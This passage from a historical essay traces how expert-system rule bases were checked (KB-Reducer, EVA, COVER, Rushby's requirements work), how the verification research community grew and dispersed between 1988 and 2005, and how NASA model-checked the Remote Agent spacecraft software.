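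Equations also weakened the guarantee that had distinguished KB-Reducer from earlier checkers. Ginsberg's method could in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in simple true-or-false rules. No program can settle every question about rules that contain arithmetic, so Williamson and Dahl used quick approximate tests, which occasionally reported errors that weren't there and overlooked real ones.

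Preece writes that none of the Boeing rule bases required the worst-case amount of computation. This is consistent with Williamson and Dahl's figures, since a program can need far less than the theoretical maximum and still run for five days. He also lists the tool as in use at Boeing, where it had analysed seven rule bases, but Williamson and Dahl describe it more cautiously as "not yet in full production use". AT&T, where the work began, never used KB-Reducer in its operations.

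### EVA

Lockheed began work on the Expert Systems Validation Associate, or EVA, in 1986 to check expert systems written in any shell. EVA was meant to translate their rules into a common logical form and pass them to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given statement. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, says they chose the programming language Prolog because it already contained a theorem prover and a database.

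To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes that its conditions hold and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. Suppose the computer maker's rules include the shortcut from a disk drive and a full cabinet straight to a second power supply. EVA would remove the shortcut, assume a disk drive and a full cabinet, and still reach the second power supply through the controller and the expansion cabinet, so the shortcut is redundant.

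To find conflicts, EVA relies on declarations of what can't be true together. Without any, it can detect that a patient is both male and not male, but it can't detect that "male" and "pregnant" conflict. If a developer declares them incompatible, EVA tries to derive both by working backward through the rules, treating each input it reaches as if the user had supplied it. If the proof succeeds, those inputs are the circumstances in which the contradiction would occur.

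This approach finds the fault that CHECK missed in the computer maker's rules, where a new rule forbids the second power supply for an order with a disk drive and a full cabinet. EVA works backward from the power supply to the expansion cabinet, then to the controller and the full cabinet, and then from the controller to the disk drive. The new rule needs the same two inputs, so they lead to both conclusions. KB-Reducer would find the same fault, but it looks for all conflicts in one pass, while EVA attempts a separate proof for each declaration.

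Stachowitz and colleagues also wanted EVA to help developers write the declarations. In one of their examples, one rule makes anything new and big expensive, and another makes anything broken and big not expensive. The rules conflict only over something new, big and broken. EVA would prompt the developer to say whether such a thing could exist and, if the answer was no, would store that as a new declaration. Other declarations would record that every submarine is a ship, or that "sub" and "submarine" mean the same thing, which matters when several people have written the rules.

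Declarations can contain mistakes too, and EVA was meant to check them against one another. Stachowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule base that allows ages from 1 to 110 for a person and from 0 to 12 for a child. Every child is a person, so a child aged 0 meets the second limit but breaks the first.

It is hard to tell how much of this worked. Preece and colleagues complain that Lockheed's papers often do not distinguish finished work from work in progress and plans, and that they contain only toy examples. The search for missing cases was no better than CHECK's, since the papers mention only a check for values that no rule covers.

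By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA, and nobody inside or outside the company was using it. One of the main reasons was that the Prolog version was hard to move to other computers. Prolog had saved the team from writing a theorem prover, but EVA was meant to work with every shell, so it had to run wherever those shells ran. An outside company was considering rewriting it in C.

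### COVER

COVER combined the earlier kinds of check and ran them in order of cost. Preece wrote the first version in Britain for a medical expert system, then developed it further at Concordia. Preece and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The integrity check looks at each rule separately. It compares the rule's conditions and conclusion with tables of what users can enter, what other rules can conclude and what the system may report. A misspelled conclusion or a condition that nothing can satisfy appears here. The work grows in proportion to the number of rules.
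2. The rule check compares rules in pairs for duplicates, subsumption and conflict. The work grows with the square of the number of rules.
3. The environment check follows chains of rules, much as KB-Reducer does, but only for the conclusions that the user selects. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially.

The first stage might take a few minutes on a workstation of the time, so a developer could repeat it after adding a few rules. The third stage often took several hours and was worth running only after major changes.

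Running the quick checks first also made the results of the slower ones easier to read. Suppose two rules draw opposite conclusions from the same fact, and two other rules can each establish that fact. The rule check reports one conflicting pair. The environment check finds a contradiction for each way of establishing the fact, so a single mistake produces several reports, and might produce dozens in a large rule base.

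COVER also searched for missing cases, which KB-Reducer didn't attempt. It tried only combinations of inputs that existing rules or chains of rules already connected, whereas the ONCOCIN checker had tried every combination of values in a group of rules. COVER started with the smallest combinations and, after finding a gap, skipped every larger combination that contained it.

COVER generated only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of data values. One rule base had 162 rules and 16 items of data with six possible values each. That makes 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations (Preece and colleagues miscalculate this as 17 trillion), of which COVER generated 168,000. For another rule base, with 49 items of three values each, it generated 11,000 out of 2.4 × 10²³.

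With these shortcuts, COVER can overlook a missing case if no rule connects the inputs involved. Preece and colleagues acknowledge this, although a page earlier they write that the shortcuts never lose a missing case. In the invented dose rules for ONCOCIN, several rules mention blood count and kidney function together, so COVER would test the combination of a low count and reduced kidney function and find that no rule covers it. If the rules' author had forgotten that the two inputs were related and written no rule mentioning both, COVER would never have tried the combination. The ONCOCIN checker would have tried it, but it would also have produced many meaningless combinations for people to review.

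COVER also raised false alarms. Preece and Shinghal describe one in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, from a check of a telephone company's fault-finding system. COVER reported that no rule covered the case where the user had replaced a fuse that had not blown. The system asks about replacing a fuse only if the fuse has blown, so no rule was needed. COVER raised the alarm because it treated the rules as statements of fact, when they also depended on the order of the questions.

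In 1992 COVER was still a research prototype, although its builders had run it on rule bases from several organisations. According to Preece and colleagues, few commercial shells included any checking, and most of those that did offered only the simple checks that Stanford had introduced ten years earlier.

### How many test cases are enough

None of these tools could check whether a rule was medically or technically correct, so developers still had to run cases through the finished system. One demanding standard for conventional software is to test every path, meaning every possible sequence of steps. A rule base has no fixed sequence, so researchers had to define its paths as the chains of rules that could run.

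Even a modest system has many paths of reasoning. In MYCIN, each step branched about 5.5 ways on average, and the average search was four steps deep. That gives 5.5⁴, or roughly 900 paths, and a specialist would have to judge the result of testing each one. The meningitis study had used ten cases. Preece adds that the figure of 900 is too low, because a real consultation follows several paths at once. A more realistic method of counting, applied to parts of ONCOCIN, gave at least 30 paths for 4 rules and at least 8,163 for 29 rules.

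EVA's test generator could produce impossible paths because it linked two rules whenever the conclusion of one matched a condition of the other. Suppose one rule says that *p* implies both *q* and not *r*, and a second requires *q* and *r*. EVA would link them because they share *q*, even though running the first rule prevents the second from running. Rushby and Crow (1990), of the research institute SRI International, proposed linking rules only when their conditions are compatible. Preece points out that this would still link the two rules in the example, since *p* is compatible with *q* and *r*. To exclude that link, the test also has to check whether the first rule's conclusions are compatible with the second rule's conditions.

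Stricter definitions remove more of the false paths but require more computing. COVER had already traced the chains, so it could also supply the paths, and each environment could be used directly as a test input. In one of Preece's examples, which has five rules, EVA's method produces four paths to test, and a single input exercises all of them.

Testing every path would still miss some errors, because two cases can follow the same path but only one gets the wrong answer. If a rule applies below a temperature of 38 degrees and the limit should have been 38.5, a patient at 36 degrees still gets the right answer, so testing that case doesn't expose the error. Miller, whose 1990 method Preece describes, expected most errors that survived earlier checks to be of this kind. He therefore wanted up to five tests for each condition: one at the value in the rule, one just below it, one just above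 it, and one far from it in each direction.

With five tests per condition, a rule with *n* conditions needs up to 5ⁿ tests, or 25 for two conditions and 15,625 for six. Miller suggested using three tests per condition, or even one, when five were too many. With three, a rule with six conditions still needs up to 729 tests.

Since nobody could run all the tests, Miller proposed to start with the faults that could do the most harm. He assumed that a complex system would always contain some bugs and tried to make sure that the remaining ones were harmless. Preece gives five of his ten classes of fault, in order of priority:

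1. Basic safety: faults that could lead to injury, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock without knowing that everyone inside is wearing a spacesuit.
2. Essential function: failures of the least that the system must be able to do.
3. Robustness: failures caused by typing errors, values out of range and other bad input.
4. Secondary function: faults in less critical features, such as help and explanations.
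5. Error metrics: faults suspected on statistical grounds, for example because a rule is unusually complicated.

A tester could identify the dangerous actions by interviewing specialists, then work backward through the rules to find inputs that led to those actions. This didn't require a complete specification, which expert systems seldom had. But Preece found no evidence that anyone had yet applied Miller's method for generating the tests.

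### What a system must do and what it should do

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a study that SRI carried out for NASA, starts from the lack of specifications. Rushby argued that without a statement of correct behaviour, people using an AI system may not notice when it fails. A wrong medical or mechanical diagnosis can look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or takes the engine apart.

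Rushby separated requirements for the system's competence from ordinary ones, such as input formats, processing speed and explanations, which developers could specify as precisely as for any other program. He divided the competence requirements into desired and minimum requirements. The desired requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually in comparison with human experts. The minimum requirement sets the worst performance allowed, including what the system must never do.

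His example was AALPS, a program built at SRI to plan the loading of army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Its users wanted plans close to the best possible, which is hard to define and even harder to check. They also needed the aircraft to stay balanced while the crew moved heavy equipment and dropped it by parachute. That requirement is exact, so a separate program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading and reject any plan that puts it outside the limits.

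Separating minimum requirements from desired ones helps with the disagreement among specialists that had made MYCIN's scores hard to interpret. Whether a prescription covered the pathogen was a much narrower question than whether it was acceptable. A hospital could have made coverage a minimum requirement and specialists' approval a desired one, although it would also have needed a limit on unnecessary drugs.

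For some minimum requirements, Rushby thought developers could go beyond testing and prove that the rules would never violate them. He demonstrated this with a toy grocery-packing system from a textbook. A bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small ones. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each, and a bag may break at 30 pounds. Trying every order of up to 100 items, chosen from the shop's six products, would take about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ tests.

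The proof takes a few lines. An empty bag is safe, so the system is safe if no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rule for large items stops at six and the rule for medium items stops at twelve, which is 24 pounds in each case. But the rule for small items allows up to 24 in a bag, and the fifteenth can bring the weight to 30 pounds. The proof therefore shows that the system is unsafe and that the rule for small items has to change.

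Preece called this approach promising but noted that researchers had mostly applied it to toy problems, and that even those took great effort. The only industrial-scale success he knew of was at IBM. A proof also needs a written requirement, whereas a tool such as COVER can look for contradictions and redundancy without one.

Checking desired requirements still meant comparing the system with some standard. Where engineers had a good model of the equipment, Rushby suggested simulating faults to see whether the expert system could diagnose them. For human judgment, he proposed a simpler standard, a weighted sum of a few measurements. Psychologists had found that such formulas worked surprisingly well. In a study of students' grades at the University of Oregon, expert judges' predictions had a validity of 0.37 (a higher figure means a closer match to the real grades), while a formula that gave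 every measurement equal weight reached 0.60.

An expert system that couldn't clearly beat such a formula was hardly worth building. The formula could also reduce the work of testing, since specialists could concentrate on the cases where it and the expert system disagreed. Because the two could agree and both be wrong, Rushby also allowed for checking a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

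### Whether anomaly checking had a theory

Rushby was more critical of the programs that looked for anomalies. He accepted that they found a significant number of problems in typical rule bases, but he objected that none of their developers had formally defined the "consistency" and "completeness" they claimed to check. The languages used to write the rules, he added, had no precise meaning either.

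The ordinary logical definition of consistency doesn't fit rules. Logicians call a set of statements consistent if all of them can be true at once. Suppose one rule concludes *q* from *p* and another concludes not *q* from *p* and *r*. The two are logically consistent, because both are true whenever *p* is false, but an engine given *p* and *r* will conclude both *q* and not *q*. Rushby credited Ginsberg with this observation and considered KB-Reducer more sophisticated than its rivals, but he included KB-Reducer in the complaint about missing definitions.

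Rushby also asked, if such crude checks found problems, "how many deeper problems must remain undetected?" He cited two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. Developers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker similar to CHECK found seven problems in the rules, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the electrical system. These rules produced no warnings, and the second system diagnosed all 14 failures correctly and took half as long to develop. Rushby thought that checkers treated the symptoms of unreliable rule bases, and that generating rules from a model might remove the cause.

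The comparison covers only one application and 14 failures, so it is weak evidence about expert systems in general. It is also of little use where no model exists, as in much of medicine.

Preece and Shinghal rejected the claim that anomaly checking lacked a theoretical foundation. They agreed that the early papers were unclear, but said it was straightforward to restate the older tools' checks exactly, and they did so in formal logic. Their definition of conflict, for instance, refers to what the rules can infer from a possible set of inputs, so it counts the two rules about *q* as conflicting if *p* and *r* can occur together.

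This answers Rushby's complaint about definitions, though largely with work done after he made it, and only partly answers his complaint about rule languages. Preece and Shinghal's definitions apply to rules that have no numerical weights and are read as statements whose order doesn't matter, and Preece writes that few realistic expert systems are purely of that kind. Preece and Shinghal would have preferred to check a cleaner description of each system's knowledge, kept separate from the working program, but none of the five systems they studied had one. Researchers also couldn't tell from exact definitions how many faults leave no anomaly.

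## How the research community grew after the crash and then dispersed, 1988–2005

Researchers presented much of their work on checking expert systems at small workshops attached to larger AI conferences. The main series began in 1988 at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). By then the second AI winter had begun, but the research grew for several more years. The workshops had shrunk by the late 1990s, and most had stopped by 2000.

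### Growth after the crash

The AAAI workshops from 1988 to 1992 produced about 125 papers, according to O'Leary's *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* (1994). The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence also held a workshop at each of its biennial meetings from 1989, and the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence held several. Two winter workshops followed in 1992 and 1993, the first at NASA in Houston. Preece wrote in 1995 that most of the major AI conferences had included a workshop on the subject for the previous five years.

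Europe also gained a separate meeting in 1991, when the European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV) was first held in Cambridge.

In 1994, about six years after the market turned, O'Leary described "an explosion of activity" over the previous five to ten years. O'Leary, who had edited the proceedings of one of the workshops, had some reason to be enthusiastic, but the number of new meetings supports the description. The figure of 125 papers is less informative about growth because it is a five-year total and doesn't show whether the later workshops were larger than the earlier ones.

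The research had also broadened. Only three of the eleven workshop papers reprinted in O'Leary's collection are about automated tools. Another three describe languages for writing expert systems that are easier to check, and the rest cover mathematical models, theory and projects abroad. The tools were still improving quickly. One called DIVER took 10 minutes to find the anomalies in a system that had taken COVER three and a half hours.

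O'Leary gives two reasons for the growth. Developers had built many expert systems since the mid-1980s, and these now needed testing. Some were also moving into aerospace and medicine, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. The organisers of EUROVAV made much the same case in their call for participants, which Lemoine (1991, *Workshop on V&V of KBS*) posted to an online discussion group. They wrote that the number of expert systems in use was still growing, and gave the example of a system that controls drug dosing, whose maker has to satisfy itself and its customers that hospital staff can rely on it. One of the ten programme committee members came from DEC, the company that ran XCON.

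This helps explain the delay. The crash hurt the companies that sold expert systems, but the need for checking depends on how many systems are in use, which can rise while sales fall. Suppose companies install 100 systems a year for five years and then only 20 a year. Sales have dropped by 80 percent, but the number of systems in use grows from 500 to 520 in the first bad year and keeps rising until companies start to retire the old ones. A bank that relied on an expert system still had to keep the system's rules correct, even if the vendor went out of business.

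### Who paid for the research

Public money was probably the other cause of the delay. O'Leary reports large projects in Europe, Japan and the United States, with funding from organisations such as ESPRIT (the European Community's information technology research programme), DARPA and NASA.

ESPRIT's VALID project produced a kit of seven tools, ranging from anomaly detectors to programs that let a developer inspect a rule base interactively. VIVA, another European project, developed a validation method that was on the programme of the 1993 AAAI workshop, according to AAAI's *Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*. The British software company Logica sponsored the first EUROVAV in association with the European Commission and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry.

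The Japanese organisation JIPDEC sponsored a checklist for evaluating expert systems. It covered productivity, security and ease of use as well as correctness, and several firms used it while developing their own systems.

Work connected with NASA was particularly concerned with practical results. The *Expert system verification and validation study* summarises a workshop that aimed to move research towards products developers could use. The participants planned a repository of experience from real projects. They also proposed benchmarks, in which a developer would run a checking tool on rule bases with planted or known errors and count how many it found. This was a sensible plan because the field had many tools but few measurements of how well they worked.

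Grants usually run for a fixed term of several years, so projects approved during a boom can continue well into the slump. This fits Europe, where *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems* (Coenen, 1999) dates a number of such projects to the late 1980s and early 1990s. It fits DARPA less well, because the agency cut its budget for expert systems sharply after 1988, just as the workshops were becoming established. O'Leary does not say how much DARPA spent on checking or when, so the agency's money may have mattered mainly at the start.

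### How the meetings ended

The AAAI workshops had become much smaller by the late 1990s. AAAI's *Verification & Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997) lists ten papers, and AAAI's *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based systems* (1998) lists eight, one of them titled "Where Do We Go From Here?" These lists may not be strictly comparable with O'Leary's count, which covers everything in the proceedings handed out at the early workshops, but a fall from an average of 25 papers to eight is too large to attribute to record-keeping. O'Leary had hoped for a second collection covering 1993 to 1998. The workshops did continue until 1998, but the 1998 workshop seems to have been the last.

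AAAI hosted a meeting on a related subject at Stanford in March 2001. The announcement, *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence* (2000), invited work on proving properties of AI systems and on measuring how thoroughly tests cover them. Two researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center chaired the meeting, and the committee included Edmund Clarke, who co-invented model checking, a technique that explores every state a system can reach. AAAI was still hosting work on the subject, but a different group had taken it up. None of the eight organisers is among those O'Leary names as organisers of the earlier workshops.

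EUROVAV declined more gradually. It met every two years, in Cambridge, Palma de Mallorca, Chambéry, Leuven and Oslo, and CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *1998 European Workshop on Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1998) records an extra workshop in Trento. The organisers of the 1991 meeting had planned for about 40 participants, to leave room for discussion. The 1999 meeting had 30 participants from ten countries. Those numbers alone gave no reason to expect the series to end.

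The participants were planning further meetings. Coenen, who co-chaired the 1999 symposium, reports a general consensus that the 2001 meeting should be in Germany, and says that the 2003 meeting would be in Poland. Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2000) end the journal version of the conference report, *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems*, by saying that plans for 2001 were "currently underway".

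The two meetings probably did not take place. *European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV)*, a page in the computer-science index dblp, lists no edition after 1999. The index could have missed a small meeting, but it includes all five earlier symposia, even the first, whose proceedings Logica published itself. EUROVAV's *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems*, an undated web page selling leftover copies of the Oslo proceedings, also mentions no later meeting.

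The Oslo programme was another sign of weakness. Coenen describes 25 talks, and there were only 30 participants. Almost everyone had come to present, so very few could have come to learn how to check their own systems.

FLAIRS, the yearly conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society, lasted longer as a meeting place. In 2000 it had a session on "Verification, Validation, and System Certification" (dblp, *13th FLAIRS Conference 2000*). By 2005 it had a track on "Evaluation and Refinement of Intelligent Systems", chaired by Rainer Knauf of the Technical University of Ilmenau and Avelino Gonzalez (FLAIRS 2005). The track ran until at least 2009, when Knauf introduced it as the *Special Track on Design, Evaluation, and Refinement of Intelligent Systems* (Knauf 2009). Its title no longer mentioned "verification" or "validation", or suggested that the track was only about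 expert systems.

### What the paper counts show

Published papers give a rough check on the record of meetings. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, searched university libraries and online repositories for work from 1985 to 2021. They combined the terms "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" with the names of nine branches of AI, including expert systems, and accepted journal articles, conference papers, books, dissertations and industry white papers. They then listed more than 200 works by year and branch. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

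| Years | Papers on expert systems | Papers on all kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | 7 | 7 |
| 1991–1995 | 10 | 12 |
| 1996–2000 | 14 | 23 |
| 2001–2005 | 2 | 13 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 | 20 |
| 2011–2015 | 2 | 13 |

No paper on expert systems in the list is later than 2015.

The sample is far from complete. For 1988 to 1992 it has eight papers on expert systems from all sources, while O'Leary counted about 125 at the AAAI workshops alone. The sample probably also favours work that was easy to find online decades later. The totals therefore don't measure the size of the field, and a difference of a few papers between two periods means little.

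The drop after 2000 is harder to dismiss. The list has four papers on expert systems from 2000 alone and only two from the next five years, which fits with the end of EUROVAV and the AAAI workshops. In this sample, published work peaked later than the workshops did, perhaps because journals are slow and researchers were still writing up finished projects. Expert systems are still the subject of 14 of the 23 papers listed from the second half of the 1990s, although Batarseh and colleagues write that they were the focus of assurance research until the early 1990s.

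The right-hand column suggests that research on checking AI continued after research on checking expert systems stopped. The list has 13 papers from 2001 to 2005, about as many as from 1991 to 1995. Five of the 13 are in the category for neural networks. The field had mostly changed its subject, and the Stanford symposium suggests that the researchers were often different too.

Batarseh and Gonzalez (2015) also write, in *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems: A Reassessment Of The Field*, that the subject had lost importance over the previous decade and that research had "reduced drastically". They name persistent software failures as one of the main reasons. This is puzzling, because failures would normally be a reason to do more checking.

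### Did the money run out?

The loss of funding explains fairly well why EUROVAV ended. Coenen writes that large European projects, such as VIVA, VITAL and VALID, had traditionally presented their results at the symposium. The project presented in 1999 was Safe-KBS, an ESPRIT project on certifying expert systems for safety-critical use. It had finished in 1998, and Coenen mentions no successor.

Only four of the 25 talks in Oslo drew on Safe-KBS, but the meeting depended on one of the project's partners, Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that certifies ships. DNV sponsored the symposium, and its employee Anca Vermesan was co-chair and local organiser. Coenen thanked DNV and Vermesan for having "made it all happen". The later page selling the proceedings gives an address for Vermesan at the satellite-communications firm Nera. The page is undated, so she may have left DNV before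 or after the next symposium was due, but in a community this small, losing one organiser could end a series.

Funding is a weaker explanation for the American workshops. DARPA made its main cuts between 1988 and 1990, when the workshops were new and producing about 25 papers a year. NASA was still interested in checking AI in 2001, when its staff chaired the Stanford symposium. It had shifted its priorities to other kinds of system rather than ended its funding.

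### Was anyone obliged to check?

In many industries, researchers who lose a grant can turn to companies that need their methods to satisfy a customer, an insurer or a regulator. A discussion in Oslo suggests that few such companies existed for expert systems. Per Martinsen of DNV, who had spoken about certifying the software in ships' control systems, claimed that certification cut premiums by 75 percent. Jeffrey Voas, co-founder of an American software-testing company, thought this showed a trust in certifiers that the software industry lacked.

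Vermesan pointed to a more basic difference. Ship owners had demanded certification, but she was not convinced that software owners wanted it, whether for expert systems or other software. Her doubts carry some weight because she worked for a certifier and had reason to hope for a market.

Her observation fits the history of the checking tools, which few companies had adopted. But demand was just as weak while the research was growing, so weak demand can't explain why the decline came when it did. It more likely explains why the field did not recover. Researchers could work without paying users while grants lasted, but when the grants ended, there was hardly anyone else to fund the work.

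### Did expert systems lose their separate identity?

The checking tools were designed for a rule base that was separate from the rest of the program, but by the late 1990s developers were often mixing rules with other techniques. The 1997 AAAI workshop included papers on groups of cooperating expert systems and on hybrid systems, and the Oslo symposium included papers on databases, business processes and diagrams that represent knowledge.

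One of the Oslo papers shows how this made checking harder. Silvie Spreeuwenberg and Rik Gerrits, of the Dutch company LibRT, had built a checker for Aion, a commercial product in which rules belong to software objects and one object can inherit rules from another. A checker for a plain rule base can read every rule from a single list, but a checker for Aion has to work out which rules each object has inherited before it can look for conflicts among them. When Vermesan asked whether this style of programming solved any of the field's problems, Gerrits replied that it let developers build better systems more efficiently but made those systems harder to test.

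The name "expert systems" had also become a liability. Antoni Ligęza, a regular participant from Cracow, justified a move towards database methods by saying that "people trust DB technology, they do not trust expert systems". Researchers who agreed had good reason to describe the same work differently.

This explanation fits the dates and accounts for the FLAIRS track's new name. Rule bases were still in use, however, and still needed checking. Banks were buying business-rule systems throughout the 1990s, and the people who maintained them had to deal with conflicts and missing cases, as XCON's developers had. But fewer people called these programs expert systems, and a researcher working under that name would have found less funding and a smaller audience.

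### Did software engineering absorb the work?

Some researchers believed that their methods were becoming part of ordinary software practice, which would mean that the community dispersed because it had succeeded. In his Oslo talk, Frans Coenen presumed that many techniques for checking rules had moved from research into the mainstream, according to an account he wrote with colleagues.

Some of the research moved towards software engineering. In *Editorial*, Plant and Preece (1996) treat it as an open question whether expert systems needed their own specification languages or could use those that software engineers already had. Their collection includes one paper on each side. In Oslo, DNV's Frode Høgberg planted faults in a sample expert system to find out whether conventional testing methods would detect them. In *Building the Right System Right*, from the 1998 AAAI workshop, Preece asks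 of expert-system projects what a software manager might ask of any project: whether the developers got it right, can keep it right as requirements change, and could do it again. The last question reflects the view, then common in software engineering, that good software comes mainly from a good development process.

All of this shows that researchers borrowed from software engineering, but it is much weaker evidence that software engineers adopted the researchers' methods. Coenen's presumption was the starting point of the talk, not its finding. Batarseh and Gonzalez cite studies that suggest the opposite, showing that developers of expert systems still lacked rigorous validation methods. If mainstream software engineering had absorbed the work by 1999, those developers should have been among the first to benefit. It may have absorbed particular techniques, but that doesn't look like the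 main reason the community broke up.

### Did disagreement over scope split the field?

At the close of the Oslo symposium, Coenen proposed that EUROVAV should cover the checking of all AI systems, and suggested adding software agents and case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one). Most delegates supported this, but Gerrits wanted to limit the symposium to true expert systems instead.

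The disagreement came too late to have caused the decline. By then the AAAI workshop had probably held its last meeting, and EUROVAV had been adding new topics for several years. The community probably debated whether to admit other subjects because it was short of papers on its original one.

The FLAIRS track widened its scope and outlived EUROVAV by a decade, which is mild evidence for Coenen's side. But this is only one case, and the track had other advantages. It was part of a larger conference, so its chairs did not have to find a sponsor, a venue and thirty participants every two years.

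The dates suggest a combination of causes. Grants and systems already in use kept the research going after the market crashed. Then the European projects finished, American funders moved on to other kinds of AI, and nobody replaced them because demand from industry was weak. The loss of the expert system as a distinct product made it harder to restart the research. It is uncertain how much each cause mattered, since O'Leary and Coenen name the funders without giving budgets, and neither followed up the people who left.

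### Where the researchers went

The researchers whose careers can be traced went in several directions. Coenen turned towards databases, where a similar problem arises because designers write rules about which data may be stored together. The University of Liverpool's *Knowledge Based System (KBS) Validation, Verification and Maintenance* lists a joint workshop for database and expert-system researchers in 1998 and a call for papers for another in 2000. Coenen hoped that each group could use the other's methods. The two fields did overlap. For example, a rule that no patient can be both male and pregnant is useful in a database as well as in a tool like EVA.

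By 1995 Preece had moved from Montreal to the University of Aberdeen and was writing about testing and the quality of the development process as well as anomalies. Susan Craw's group at the Robert Gordon University, also in Aberdeen, worked on programs that repair faulty rules. These programs used the results of anomaly checks and test cases to locate a fault, and proposed a change for a developer to approve. The group gave two of the Oslo talks.

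Knauf and Gonzalez kept working on how to check expert systems the longest. Batarseh and colleagues list nine papers on the subject from after 2000, and four of them are by two overlapping groups, Knauf and colleagues and Batarseh and Gonzalez. Batarseh then led the 2021 survey, which covers machine learning, computer vision and other branches of AI. It lists more than a hundred works from 2016 onwards, none of them on expert systems.

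## Checking spacecraft autonomy and neural networks, 1997–2017

NASA had helped to pay for the expert-system workshops, but it also had AI programs of its own to fly, and some of its engineers were still working on assurance after the workshops ended. In 1997 they began checking Remote Agent, the program that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for part of a week in May 1999. They also spent more than a decade on neural networks that learn to fly a damaged aircraft. (A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts.)

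### Checking Remote Agent before launch

Remote Agent had a planner that turned mission goals into a schedule of tasks, a diagnostic program that looked for failures, and a program called the Executive that carried out the schedule. The Executive ran many tasks at once, and they could interfere with each other, for example if one tried to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. So a task had to lock a setting before changing it. A background task called the daemon stayed idle until something changed, then compared the locked settings with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked setting didn't match, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

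Some faults in a concurrent program appear only when the steps of its tasks run in a particular order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester has little control over which one occurs. A model checker checks every order, at least in a simplified model of the program. If one violates a stated requirement, the checker prints the steps that led to the violation.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA group applied the SPIN model checker to part of the Executive in April and May 1997. The group rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp as a 500-line model and set two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and if a locked setting failed, every task relying on it had to stop.

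SPIN found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The first four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. (The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors.) According to the Remote Agent programmers, other methods would probably have missed them.

A typical run took between half a second and 20 seconds, but writing the model took about 12 person-weeks. The group simplified the program informally, without proving that the model kept every fault in the original. An error in the model was good evidence of a fault in the program, since the programmers could look for it in the Lisp code, but finding no errors would have been much weaker evidence that the program was correct.

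### The failure in flight

The project relied on conventional tests, not SPIN, to qualify Remote Agent for flight. These tests exposed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. Operators could also disable Remote Agent with a single command.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, with 70 percent of the objectives achieved, the operators noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks in the Executive had stopped, each waiting for the other. Each event had a counter that recorded new signals, so that a task could check for one before going to sleep, but the check and the sleep were separate steps:

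1. Task A checks the counter, finds no new signal from task B, and prepares to sleep until one arrives.
2. Before A is asleep, the computer switches to task B, which sends its signal. A is not yet waiting, so the signal wakes nobody.
3. Task B goes to sleep until it receives a signal from A.
4. The computer switches back to A, which has already checked the counter and goes to sleep too.

Two years earlier, the group had used SPIN to find the same pattern in the daemon, and had suggested fixing it by preventing the computer from switching tasks between the check and the sleep. The fault that stopped Remote Agent was in another part of the Executive and had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground.

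The operators found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. They wrote a patch but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault was very unlikely to recur. The official report, *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, dates the experiment from 17 to 21 May. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced the experiment's success in June.

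That Friday, the model-checking group took up a challenge from the Remote Agent team to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled these lines without knowing what their colleagues suspected, and by Sunday morning a model checker had reported the deadlock. Members of both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997, so the test was not entirely blind, and the model checker confirmed a suspicion that people had already reached by reading the code.

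Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the earlier check did not prevent the failure. The check was meant to evaluate the technique, so the group was neither assigned nor staffed to check the whole Executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Working in the same agency gave the researchers access to real code and to programmers who took their findings seriously, but nobody required their check before flight.

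The 1997 work led to better tools. Translating Lisp by hand had taken the most work, so the group built Java PathFinder, which automatically translates programs written in Java, a more widely used language, into SPIN's language. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that engineers later used model checking on NASA's K9 rover, and that the avionics company Rockwell Collins used it on a flight guidance system for business and regional jets.

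### Why a learning network defeats a one-time test

Model checking suits programs that move between distinct states, such as locked and unlocked. It is much harder to apply to a controller whose values vary continuously, and NASA was building one that also changed itself. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15. In a fact sheet, NASA listed both flying neural networks and developing procedures for checking them among the project's objectives.

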